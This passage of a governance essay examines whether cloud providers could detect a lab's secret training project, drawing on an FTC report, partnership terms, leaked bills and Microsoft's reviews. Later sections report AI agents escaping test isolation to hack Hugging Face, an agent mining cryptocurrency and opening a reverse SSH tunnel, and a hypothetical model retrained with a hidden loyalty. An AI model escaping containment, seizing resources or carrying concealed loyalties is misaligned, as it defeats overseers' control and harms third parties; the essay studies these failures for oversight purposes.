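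However, a record of the software doesn't show the purpose of a run, which can depend entirely on the training examples. The system would also have to record which data the program used, and someone independent would have to examine that data before approving it. The checker would also need a complete list of the lab's machines, or the people running the secret project could use servers that don't send records. The provider could supply that list from its billing records, but only if the lab's directors had arranged this before the project began.

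## What partners learn through licences, shared engineers and chip design

A provider that can't tell from its machines what a training run is for might learn it from the lab. The biggest partnerships cover much more than computing, and under some of them providers have studied a lab's research methods, exchanged engineers with it and designed chips for its future models. People who do that work can learn things that data on power use doesn't show.

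The best public evidence is still the FTC staff report on the three early partnerships. The agency ordered the five companies involved to hand over their agreements and internal documents, and its evidence from them runs to September 2024. Staff removed names and blacked out passages to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which provider did what. Many of the findings apply to "at least one" partnership, which could mean one, two or all three. Microsoft is a natural but unconfirmed guess for many of these passages because its published rights are the broadest.

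### Engineers, meetings and methods

At least one partnership provided for the companies to exchange employees, who could join teams at the partner company, develop products with them and spend most of their working time there. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. Another document describes interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on training models, improving fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and researching new model designs. FTC staff don't say whether that happened.

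They also don't say which way the employees moved. A provider's engineer working at the lab might overhear something about a hidden project, while a lab's engineer working at the provider would bring only what they already knew and could choose what to share.

The labs also met their providers regularly to resolve problems blocking their work. These meetings bring together people who understand the training and people who understand the machines. But the lab knows which run has the problem, and a group hiding a project could leave its problem off the agenda or attribute it to another run.

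Multiple partnerships gave the provider access to some of the lab's core technology, which can include models, training methods and source code. In certain cases the provider could test this technology or sell products based on it. Staff also describe direct access to the specifications of new models and to the methods for developing and testing them. Early in one partnership, the provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the companies might share. (Pretraining is the long first run that creates a model.)

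A lab can use the same training method for many models. A provider that knows the method can make better sense of the lab's error logs and might recognise an unusual run, but it doesn't find out each time the lab uses the method.

Providers also received forecasts of what AI developers would need from data centres, and one called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball". A lab that planned a secret project on 80,000 chips would have to include them in such a forecast under some description. It could leave out the 5,000-chip project, which is small enough to be lost in rounding.

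| What FTC staff found | How widely | Could it reveal a hidden project? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees exchanged between the companies | At least one partnership | By chance |
| Regular meetings about blocking problems | No number given | If the group raised its own problem |
| Access to models, methods or source code | Multiple partnerships | If the access covers unreleased work |
| Provider's executives can advise the lab | At least one partnership | Only if the lab's executives mention it |
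| Advance notice of important decisions | At least one partnership | Only if the lab sends the notice |
| Contractual duty to share financial and performance data | At least one partnership | Unlikely |
| Provider has the outputs of the lab's models and plans to train on them | At least one provider | Unlikely |
| Joint plans for the provider's chips | Multiple providers | Only if the project needs something new |

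Two FTC commissioners supported only part of the report. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), which Commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined, dissents from Section 5, where staff discuss how the partnerships might affect competition. Holyoak didn't dispute any particular finding about shared information. She valued the report for describing these partnerships in more detail than anything published before, but pointed out that it relies on snapshots and partly on public reporting. Everything in the table comes from Section 4, which she did not dissent from.

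### What an embedded engineer could notice

A provider's engineer who works in the team that keeps a lab's training jobs running knows the lab's current projects, who works on them and roughly how many chips each one uses. A technician in the data centre who sees a faulty chip lacks this context. If 5,000 chips had been busy for a month under a project name that nobody in the team recognised, the engineer might casually ask colleagues about it.

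The engineer can therefore help with the fourth premise, that someone at the provider can tell the project is being hidden. People who work inside the lab are much more likely than people who read usage records to learn who has heard of a project.

It's less clear how often this would happen. Suppose that 1% of the people working inside a lab come from a provider. The figure is invented, but at Anthropic, which according to Mowshowitz had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, it would mean about 53 people. If five people outside the secret group come across signs of the project, and it is a matter of luck who they are, the chance that at least one of them works for the provider is

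1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%.

If 50 people come across it, the chance rises to just under 40%. But nearly 50 of the lab's own employees would then have seen it too, so the provider's engineer makes a difference mainly if they would do something those employees wouldn't.

A lab would also have some control over who found out, because it can choose where visiting engineers sit and what they can open. It has a respectable reason to keep them away from its most sensitive work. In the section that Holyoak dissented from, FTC staff cite an internal document about the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. Executives could mention that risk whenever they wanted visitors out of a project, and most employees would find the explanation sensible.

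### Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's unreleased models

Microsoft has had the broadest published rights of any provider. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to do so.

At that time Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would instead have a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity. Such a right generally lets its holder take a deal before anyone else, so OpenAI would have had to tell Microsoft about new capacity it wanted. Microsoft had also approved OpenAI building more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training, so it knew that some of OpenAI's most sensitive work might move to machines Microsoft didn't run.

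The first-refusal right ended in October 2025, when the companies signed a new agreement. According to OpenAI's summary (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models and systems, were to last only through 2030. They would end earlier if an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can.

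OpenAI gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research in this sense. A secret project would probably produce this kind of model. The insiders in the earlier example, who alter a model to serve their own interests and use it inside the company, don't plan to sell it. The October terms therefore gave Microsoft some claim on such models.

Otherwise the research category excludes model weights, model architecture and the code for fine-tuning and running models, to which Microsoft kept separate rights. The summary is too short to show how this works for the weights of an internal model. The natural reading is that the whole model, including its weights, counts as research, so the earlier end date applies to it.

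The AGI condition was supposed to end Microsoft's research rights once AGI was built, but on paper the rights would continue if it were built in secret. The panel's job was to check a declaration by OpenAI, and people who had built such a system in secret would have no reason to declare it.

In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the October terms still applied and that they continued to work closely on research, engineering and product development.

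Two months later they amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) says it still has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", but that the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention research.

| Date | Microsoft's notice of new capacity | Rights to models and products | Rights to research, including internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First refusal | Not part of the change | Not part of the change |
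| October 2025 | First refusal ends | Through 2032 | Through 2030 or until verified AGI |
| February 2026 | No change | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | No change announced | Through 2032, but not exclusive | Not mentioned |

Losing exclusivity doesn't reduce what Microsoft can learn, because it can still use the technology it could use before. OpenAI can now license the same technology to other companies, so more partners could have some knowledge of its models.

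The missing research rights matter much more. If they lapsed in April 2026, Microsoft lost its claim on the models that OpenAI keeps for itself, though it kept its licence to the models that OpenAI sells.

There is a reasonable case that Microsoft's rights to access OpenAI's research survived the new deal. The companies described the deal as an amendment, and amendments normally leave the rest of a contract alone. The announcement also lists other things Microsoft gave up, such as exclusivity, and giving up access to the research would have been a big concession to leave out.

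On the other hand, the companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership, and they seem to have removed at least one term that depended on AGI. Under the October agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Under the amendment, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The research rights depended on the same panel, so the negotiators must at least have thought about them. The rights probably survived in some form, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this without the contract.

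### An observer in OpenAI's boardroom

Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, a role that usually allows someone to attend meetings and read board papers but not vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, a decision Reuters linked at the time to pressure from competition regulators. According to the FTC staff report, a company spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, and that there would be regular stakeholder meetings about OpenAI's progress and about working together on safety and security.

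Before that, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was a director of both companies for more than three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

A board observer hears what the directors hear, so is little help in exposing a project that executives are hiding from the board. But Microsoft's observer also worked for the company that hosted OpenAI's training runs. If the chief executive had told the directors that OpenAI was training two large models, and Microsoft's engineers knew of a third, the observer could have been the only person at the meeting able to notice the discrepancy.

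For this to work, the Azure engineers would have had to recognise the third run as a separate project, and someone would have had to brief the observer before the meeting. There's no public sign that Microsoft ever used the seat this way. A stakeholder meeting is a weaker substitute for the seat because OpenAI presumably decides what to present, and Microsoft doesn't find out what the directors have heard.

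Competition policy probably makes secret projects harder for a provider to notice. A regulator that worries about a provider's influence over a lab will tend to want the provider out of the lab's board meetings. FTC staff also worry that providers could use what they learn from labs to develop competing products. These concerns are fair, but if companies respond by sharing less, fewer people at the provider will be able to tell when the lab's account of its work leaves something out.

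### Designing chips together

A provider that designs accelerators has to predict years in advance what labs will want to run on them. It must choose how much memory each chip has, how quickly chips can exchange data and which number formats they handle best. A lab can help by running its models on early versions and reporting where the chips spend time waiting.

Multiple providers have described joint chip design work with AI labs, either to the FTC or in public. Anthropic has described a "deep collaboration" with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designers, on future generations of Trainium. Microsoft shared designs for its Maia chip with OpenAI, and the two companies refined the chip and tested it with OpenAI's models. In April 2026 Microsoft still listed next-generation chips among the companies' joint projects.

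Both sides can gain from joint design. In at least one partnership, a participant estimated that it had given the provider more performance for its money. At least one provider also wanted to make sure that a major lab wasn't training its models only on a competitor's chips.

The chip designers learn roughly what shape the lab expects its models to have. If the lab asks for twice as much memory per chip, they might guess that it plans to train larger models or have them read longer documents. But they don't necessarily need to see a real model. The lab could give them a test program that performs the same calculations on random numbers and puts much the same strain on the chip.

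A chip may take years to design, and the lab then uses it for many kinds of models. Chip designers can therefore know a lot about the lab's long-term plans without knowing what it is training this month. The 5,000-chip project alters a model that already runs on the existing chips, so the group has no reason to talk to the designers about it.

A partner might learn of a large secret model through software if the model had an unusual design. Code that controls a chip is often specific to that type of chip. Amazon's Neuron software, for instance, works only with Amazon's own AI chips. If a new model relied on a calculation that Neuron handled slowly, the lab's engineers might ask Amazon to improve it. Someone at Amazon would then know that the lab was trying something new, but would have no reason to think that the lab's directors hadn't heard about it.

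Getting a lab's software to run well on another company's platform can also take a long time. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and a change to its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. Engineers at the two companies presumably had a lot to discuss during that time. A lab needs less help after the move, so the provider may learn most about the lab's work near the start of the partnership.

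Amazon probably works more closely with Anthropic's training engineers than Google does. Anthropic called Amazon its primary training partner in October 2025, even as it announced a large expansion of its use of Google's TPUs, and again the following April, when it signed for more. FTC staff give examples of joint chip design involving Amazon and Microsoft but none involving Google, though a redaction could conceal one. Google also has its own frontier lab to test its chips, so it needs Anthropic's advice less.

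### Shares without votes

Google's shares in Anthropic, like Amazon's, carry no votes, so they give it little access to the lab's research. According to Mowshowitz, both companies receive Class N shares, which Anthropic says are held mainly by strategic business partners. These shares generally become ordinary voting shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* adds that Amazon can't own more than 12% of Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent, has an option to buy up to $10 billion of additional Class N shares when Anthropic sells shares to the public. These would increase Alphabet's financial interest, but it couldn't use them to elect a director who would question Anthropic's executives.

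The contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus don't reveal much about shared research either. Rijo counts 33 exhibits, including five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and Broadcom, along with an investors' rights agreement and a chip lease. None of the documents he lists is an agreement to exchange engineers or design chips together. This is only weak evidence that no such agreement exists, because US rules let a company black out terms it considers both confidential and immaterial, and Anthropic has done so extensively.

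An investors' rights agreement like this one usually entitles large shareholders to documents such as financial statements and budgets. A budget might have a line for computing, but it wouldn't normally break that spending down by training run.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft learn more about Anthropic's business from reselling Claude. They bill the customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that the providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, and says that seeing Anthropic's prices could affect how they allocate computing.

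Resellers can also learn of a model before its release. At least one partnership in the FTC study required the lab to offer its models on the provider's cloud as soon as it offered them on its own service. The provider's staff would have needed some warning to prepare for the launch, so they would have heard about a model before the public did, but only because the lab planned to sell it.

A cloud provider might sell the result of a hidden project without knowing it. If a few insiders altered Claude to favour them and released it as a routine update, the three clouds would offer the altered version to their customers. The providers' engineers could ask it as many questions as they liked, but they would probably never see the difference if it behaved differently only when, say, an Anthropic director asked it for advice.

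### Asking about a project nobody has mentioned

Even with a right to see a lab's work, Microsoft can't ask for a model it doesn't know exists.

The October 2025 terms offered a partial way around this because they describe a whole category of models. Microsoft could have asked OpenAI about every model intended only for internal use or research, without naming any of them. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to answer, because its summary mentions a licence to use such models but no obligation to disclose that they exist.

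Even if OpenAI had to send Microsoft a list every three months, an OpenAI employee would write it. An employee who didn't know about the hidden project would list what the research managers told them and unknowingly leave the project out. Microsoft would receive the same list if the employee belonged to the secret group and left the project out on purpose.

Microsoft could compare the list with its own usage records. A block of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the hidden project uses 3.6 million of them. If the listed models accounted for 90% of the total, and OpenAI attributed the remaining 7.2 million hours to failed runs and small experiments, the project would take up only half of that gap. An 80,000-chip project would leave a gap too large to explain this way. But Microsoft could check only its own machines, and OpenAI now has several other hosts.

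A list would still make concealment harder, because the people hiding a project could no longer just say nothing. They would have to let a false written statement go to a major shareholder, and perhaps persuade a lawyer or manager to approve it. Some people who would keep quiet about a project wouldn't be willing to do that.

Under a duty to give notice, the provider doesn't need to know what to ask, but the lab decides what is important enough to report. Executives who are hiding a project won't send a notice about it. If a handful of engineers are hiding the project from the executives, the people responsible for sending notices won't know there is anything to report.

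Everyday contact between engineers has neither of these problems. A visiting engineer can notice a strange job name without having asked for a list, and a chip specialist can receive a bug report about a model that isn't in any forecast. This contact also makes the contractual rights more useful. An engineer who has heard a project's name probably can't demand to see the model, but their employer might be able to, and would now know what to ask for.

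A careful group would try to choose a host that avoids that contact. If Amazon's engineers know Anthropic's training teams best, the group could use Nvidia chips from a provider that supplies computing capacity and little else. Anthropic already trains on Nvidia chips, so the move might take little effort.

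## When a provider counts as aware of a project

If an Amazon engineer hears an odd project name while working with Anthropic's training team, it doesn't follow that Amazon is aware of the project. The engineer might forget the name, or mention it only to a colleague who has no say over the Anthropic account.

### Five steps

Information has to get through five steps before a provider counts as aware of a secret project:

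1. A system records a fact, for example that 5,000 chips have been busy for three weeks.
2. Someone can look the fact up. The provider has kept the record, at least one employee has permission to open it, and there is a practical way to find it.
3. Someone notices it. A person sees the record and thinks it deserves a second look.
4. Someone understands it. That person, or a colleague they ask, works out that the chips are running a separate project and that the lab is hiding it.
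5. Someone with authority to act hears about it and understands it too.

Amazon can have the logs of a project without knowing about the project, because software records far more than people can read. No employee of Alibaba Cloud, for example, noticed more than a tiny fraction of the attacks that the company's default protection blocked in March 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *Security posture report* (2026) puts the average at 5.992 billion a day, or about 69,000 a second.

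The second step can fail because the relevant records are kept in separate systems. A firewall stores network addresses, a scheduler stores job names and a finance system stores account numbers. To find out which project sent a particular burst of traffic, an employee may have to get permission from three teams and then match records from all three systems by time.

Technical records mostly help with the first half of the fourth step. They may show that 5,000 chips are doing one job, but not who at the lab has heard of it.

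At the fifth step, an account manager usually isn't senior enough, because they can ask the lab questions but probably can't suspend its servers or write to its directors. A line in a weekly summary wouldn't be enough either if the executive who read it took it for routine news.

A provider whose managers tell staff never to look into what a lab is training counts as unaware under this definition. That is because the claim about outside hosting is that a second company will find out about a project, and a provider that has arranged not to find out is no use to the lab's board. This may seem too lenient, but a court or the public could still hold the provider responsible.

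### Holding every piece

Suppose the people behind the 5,000-chip project call it Harbour. Four employees of the provider each come across part of the story:

- A network engineer sees 5,000 chips that have exchanged data only with one another for three weeks.
- A support engineer reads an error log in which the job's name is Harbour.
- The account manager has a slide from last month on which the lab listed the models it was training, and Harbour isn't on it.
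- A member of the investment team has talked to one of the lab's directors about its research plans, and the director said nothing about a project of this kind.

Each of these facts is ordinary on its own. Clusters run big jobs, jobs have names, slides leave things out, and directors don't mention everything. Together, they would give a sensible manager good reason to ask questions. But the provider could have all four facts for years without anyone connecting them, even if every employee followed the rules and did their job competently.

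If each of the four had an independent one-in-ten chance of mentioning their fact to the same manager, the manager would hear all four facts one time in 10,000. The real chance is higher because a manager who found the first fact strange would look for the others, though none of these facts looks strange by itself.

Limits on sharing information within a provider also make it harder to say whether the provider is aware of a project. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have separate cloud, investment and AI teams, and a lab may insist that its usage records stay within the cloud business. Investment staff may hold confidential financial information about the lab, and once the lab is publicly traded, the provider has another legal reason to limit who sees that information.

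The barrier between a provider's own AI team and its customers' records probably matters most. The researchers who train Gemini are the people at Google best able to judge whether one of Anthropic's training runs is unusual, but they are also the people Anthropic most wants to keep away from its records. A specialist cloud provider such as CoreWeave doesn't develop frontier models, so it may need fewer internal barriers, but it also has fewer people who could recognise an unusual run.

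These walls don't restrict senior executives. A provider's chief executive can ask for reports from the cloud, investment and AI teams. But chief executives mostly read summaries, and a project that takes 5% of one customer's chips for a month would rarely appear in one.

### What OpenAI's own staff missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they escaped through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they had also turned into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200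 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Although no lab executive was hiding anything, this case is useful because OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives an unusually detailed account of who in a company had which piece of information, and when.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
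| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued in June |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders linked a scan of the internal network to an ExploitGym run that used Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They fixed the known flaws, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
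| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had been hacked | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on accounts linked to Artifactory | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes |

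By 27 June, some of OpenAI's staff had reached the fourth step, or most of it. They knew about the message board and which test the agents were taking. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or see the significance of the agents' messages. The agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

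OpenAI owned the agents, could read their reasoning, ran the monitoring tools and badly wanted to prevent this kind of behaviour, but the information still took weeks to reach the right people. A cloud provider's staff would be looking at somebody else's project, with less information and less reason to worry, so I expect they would do worse.

The connection with Hugging Face became clear when the company compared records with OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and it said its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Similarly, a provider and a lab's directors could each hold part of the evidence about Harbour and not see a problem until they talked.

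OpenAI attributes the alerts to its own monitoring and doesn't say that any cloud provider noticed the activity. Wijk and colleagues left OpenAI's investigation process out of scope.

### A firewall alert in Alibaba's cloud

In one published case, a cloud company's security system gave the first sign of unauthorised activity during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an AI agent that uses tools and runs code.

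Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from a team's training servers. Some looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated it as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs.

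The researchers then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their own training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. Without being told to, the agent had mined cryptocurrency on some of the team's GPUs and, in one case, opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that can let someone outside control the machine.

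The firewall covered the first step and the third, which is bringing the matter to a person's attention, but it couldn't cover the fourth. The customer's training logs showed that no hacker had broken in, but someone at Alibaba Cloud with only the firewall's records could reasonably have concluded that one had.

It isn't clear that anyone at Alibaba Cloud looked at the alerts. The researchers describe their own emergency meeting but don't mention one at the provider. The security company Trend Micro says in an older guide to mining attacks on Alibaba's servers that once the security software has sent a notification, it is up to the customer to stop the activity. That works well if the customer wants to know, but if the lab's contact for security alerts were a member of the Harbour group, the alert would go to the people hiding the project.

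This case has other limits as evidence. The researchers and the cloud belong to the same corporate family, so it is weak evidence of how an outside host would behave. The firewall also reacted to network traffic that broke its rules. The agent's mining is the part of the case most like a hidden training run, since it took chips away from approved work, but the first clue to it was the traffic it produced. Harbour's chips would exchange data with one another inside the cluster, as chips in approved training jobs do, so a firewall like this one would probably have nothing to flag.

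This kind of alert is most useful against a project hidden from the lab's own leadership. The ROME team did not know what its agent was doing when it received the warning.

The report was also public for over two months before it got much attention. It appeared in December 2025, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) is dated 9 March. Anyone could have read about the incident during that time, but only by finding a few paragraphs on safety data in a long paper about training software.

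### The leaked bills

Two leaks in 2025 show that companies keep detailed records of what a lab spends on the cloud. In *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, the technology writer Ed Zitron published Anthropic's monthly payments to Amazon's cloud, to the nearest $100,000. They rose from $52.9 million in January 2024 to $518.9 million in September 2025. He also had at least some of the breakdown by product. For instance, when the bill grew by $59.1 million in March 2025, most of the increase was for computing, and the monthly cost of Amazon's S3 storage service was $2 million higher than in January.

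Even with figures this precise, a $7.2 million project would be hard to find. Between January and September 2025, the monthly bill changed by more than $7.2 million every month except July, when it rose by $1.8 million. A project on reserved chips wouldn't change the bill at all.

Zitron tried to explain the movements anyway. He thinks the rise of about $65 million in May probably came from the final training of two new Claude models, plus some testing. He attributes most of September's $135.2 million rise to customers who used far more computing than they paid for, but says any other costs may have come from training runs for two models that Anthropic was about to release. He presents these explanations as guesswork. Although he had noticed the numbers and was highly motivated to understand them, he couldn't tell how much of the money went on training.

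The second leak shows part of that distinction. Zitron reports in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* that OpenAI spent about $12.4 billion on inference (running finished models to produce answers) on Microsoft's Azure between January 2024 and September 2025. His quarterly figures rise from $546.8 million to $3.648 billion. He had no figures for training and doesn't say which company's documents he saw, but that company's accounts evidently list inference separately from OpenAI's other spending on Azure. If Microsoft's accounts do, its finance staff could learn roughly how much OpenAI spends on training, as long as each job is under the right heading.

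Neither company has publicly confirmed its figures. Anthropic's come from unnamed people with direct knowledge of its Amazon bills, and Zitron says he checked the figures with other sources. They leave out spending on Google's cloud. They also show the cash Anthropic paid after discounts and credits, so any computing it bought with credits would be missing.

Zitron's figures for OpenAI come from documents that he viewed and discussed with a Financial Times reporter. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the newspaper. The figures put OpenAI's inference spending at $5.02 billion in the first half of 2025, about twice what The Information had reported as the company's entire cost of revenue. Zitron says he can't reconcile the two.

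Later evidence makes the overall scale more believable. Zitron's *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%* cites Microsoft's disclosures and Bloomberg's analysis to report that OpenAI contributed $24.1 billion to Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026. The leaked documents show about $4.1 billion in inference and revenue-share payments for the first quarter of that year. The two figures are consistent if OpenAI's spending kept growing, but the comparison doesn't verify the figures for any particular quarter.

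At least one person with access to these records was willing to describe them to a journalist. But neither leak revealed a hidden project, and it is hard to see how either could have.

### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft's investigation of an Israeli military unit, which took two attempts, is the best public example of a provider working out what an important customer was doing.

In early 2025, Microsoft employees and members of the public raised concerns about press reports that Israel's military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further. Between them, they interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken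 Microsoft's terms of service.

On 6 August the Guardian published a much more specific story, from a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. According to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), the journalists reported that a military surveillance agency was storing large numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Nine days later, Microsoft said the "additional and precise allegations" deserved a full and urgent review. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling for the review, with technical help from a consultancy.

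On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the first results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company had searched its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened any of the ministry's content. It found evidence in these records that supported elements of the Guardian's story, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, while the review continued.

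Some of the storage records presumably existed in May. Microsoft hasn't explained why the first review missed them, but a likely reason is that those reviewers wanted to know whether anyone had used its technology to harm people, and a storage bill can't show that. The second group of reviewers knew which unit, service and kind of file to look for.

Even then, they could learn only part of what they needed from the records. A storage bill shows how much data a customer keeps and where, but not that the files are recordings of phone calls. They learned that from the journalists. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

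Microsoft went through the five steps in an unusual order. Its leaders heard the allegation first, from a newspaper, and then sent people to look up records that nobody with authority seems to have understood before. The information didn't have to travel up through the company, which is where it got stuck at OpenAI. (This is Microsoft's own account, and it doesn't mention whether any of its engineers or salespeople had already suspected something.)

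The case also helps to show that a provider counts as aware of a project once someone there has a well-founded belief that it exists, even if nobody has proved it or opened any files. Smith had support for only parts of a story, and the review wasn't finished, but Microsoft cut off services to a government on that basis. It would be strange to say that Microsoft was still unaware on 25 September.

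A provider could learn quite a lot about Harbour from a similar review. Microsoft treated its employees' emails and messages as business records, so reviewers could presumably read what a support engineer wrote to a colleague about a lab's job without accessing the lab's data. They could also match those messages with the dates and chip counts in the usage records.

They would still see only what had passed through their own company. In May, Microsoft said it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli ministry did on other companies' clouds. The unit may have exploited this limit. The Guardian, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story. It also cited intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer the data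 to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

### Tips, alerts and routine reviews

Some of these discoveries began with an automatic alert and others with information from outside. None of them began with a routine review.

| Case | What prompted it | Who supplied the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's first review | Concern among employees and the public about press reports | Nobody, as it found no breach |
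| Microsoft's second review | A detailed newspaper investigation | The journalists' sources |
| ROME | An automatic alert from the provider's firewall | The researchers, from their own logs |
| Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI | An automatic alert from OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's responders, with help from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's bills | Leaks to a journalist | Nobody, beyond informed guesses |

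This sample is small and skewed. If a provider's monthly check turned up something odd about a lab, an account manager would probably phone the lab, and the public would never hear about it. Routine reviews may therefore catch more than these cases suggest. But Microsoft's first review was far more thorough than a routine check, with dozens of interviews and an outside firm, and it found nothing.

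Rule violations and machine faults trigger alerts, so alerts are unlikely to expose Harbour unless its run fails in a way that brings in the provider's staff.

A tip can get around this problem, but it has to come from someone who already knows or suspects, such as a lab employee who has heard about Harbour or a director who has noticed that the research budget doesn't add up. The provider can then confirm the story, even though it didn't discover the secret. Confirmation is valuable because a director with only one nervous employee's word may hesitate to confront the chief executive.

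The provider can confirm more when a tip is more precise. A tip such as "The lab is hiding something" would leave reviewers in the same position as Microsoft's reviewers in May. A tip such as "They used 5,000 chips at the Virginia site in March, and the job was called Harbour" would give them a place, a date and a name to search for.

The tip would also have to arrive early for anyone to stop the run. Microsoft took 50 days after the Guardian's article to send Smith's email. At that speed, a 30-day training run that began on the day of the tip would end 20 days before the provider counted as aware of it.

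## Five possible secret projects and what a provider would see

A run on 50,000 chips and a day's work on 64 chips leave a provider with very different records, though either could be dangerous. The calculations for the five hypothetical projects below assume Nvidia H100s at $2 an hour each, running at 40% of their theoretical peak speed in training and, as a rough guess, at 10% when a model is answering queries.

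| Project | Chips | Time | Operations | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run on newly ordered chips | 50,000 | 60 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | $144 million |
| The same run on reserved chips | 50,000 | 60 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | Nothing extra |
| Retraining that creates a hidden loyalty | 64 | 1 day | 2.2 × 10^21 | $3,072 |
| Private use of a finished model | 1,000 | 90 days | 7.8 × 10^23 | $4.3 million |
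| Frontier run in the lab's own data centre | 50,000 | 60 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | No rent |

The biggest training runs of late 2026 are probably larger than 10^26 operations, which would make them even easier to notice.

### A frontier run on newly ordered chips

Suppose a lab's chief executive wants to train a new frontier model without telling the other directors, and orders 50,000 chips for the purpose.

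The provider's account managers and sales engineers would know the details of the order, and a request for 50,000 chips on one fast network strongly suggests training. Capacity planners would have to find roughly 70 megawatts of electricity for the run, assuming each chip needs about as much power as those at Colossus-1. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* reports more than 300 megawatts for over 220,000 GPUs at that site, or about 1.4 kilowatts each.

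Some of these people would hear about it long before the run, because Anthropic generally buys computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

The order could also involve several companies. *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report about a planned site in Texas. Hut 8 is developing the site, Nvidia holds the lease, Lambda would supply the cloud service and Anthropic would use it. All four could know about a large new cluster before any of its chips were switched on.

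Once the run began, the provider's engineers would see 50,000 chips exchanging data as one group and regularly saving copies of a very large model. Some providers also train large models themselves and employ people who would recognise this at once. Anthropic, for example, rents capacity at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, according to a May 2026 SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

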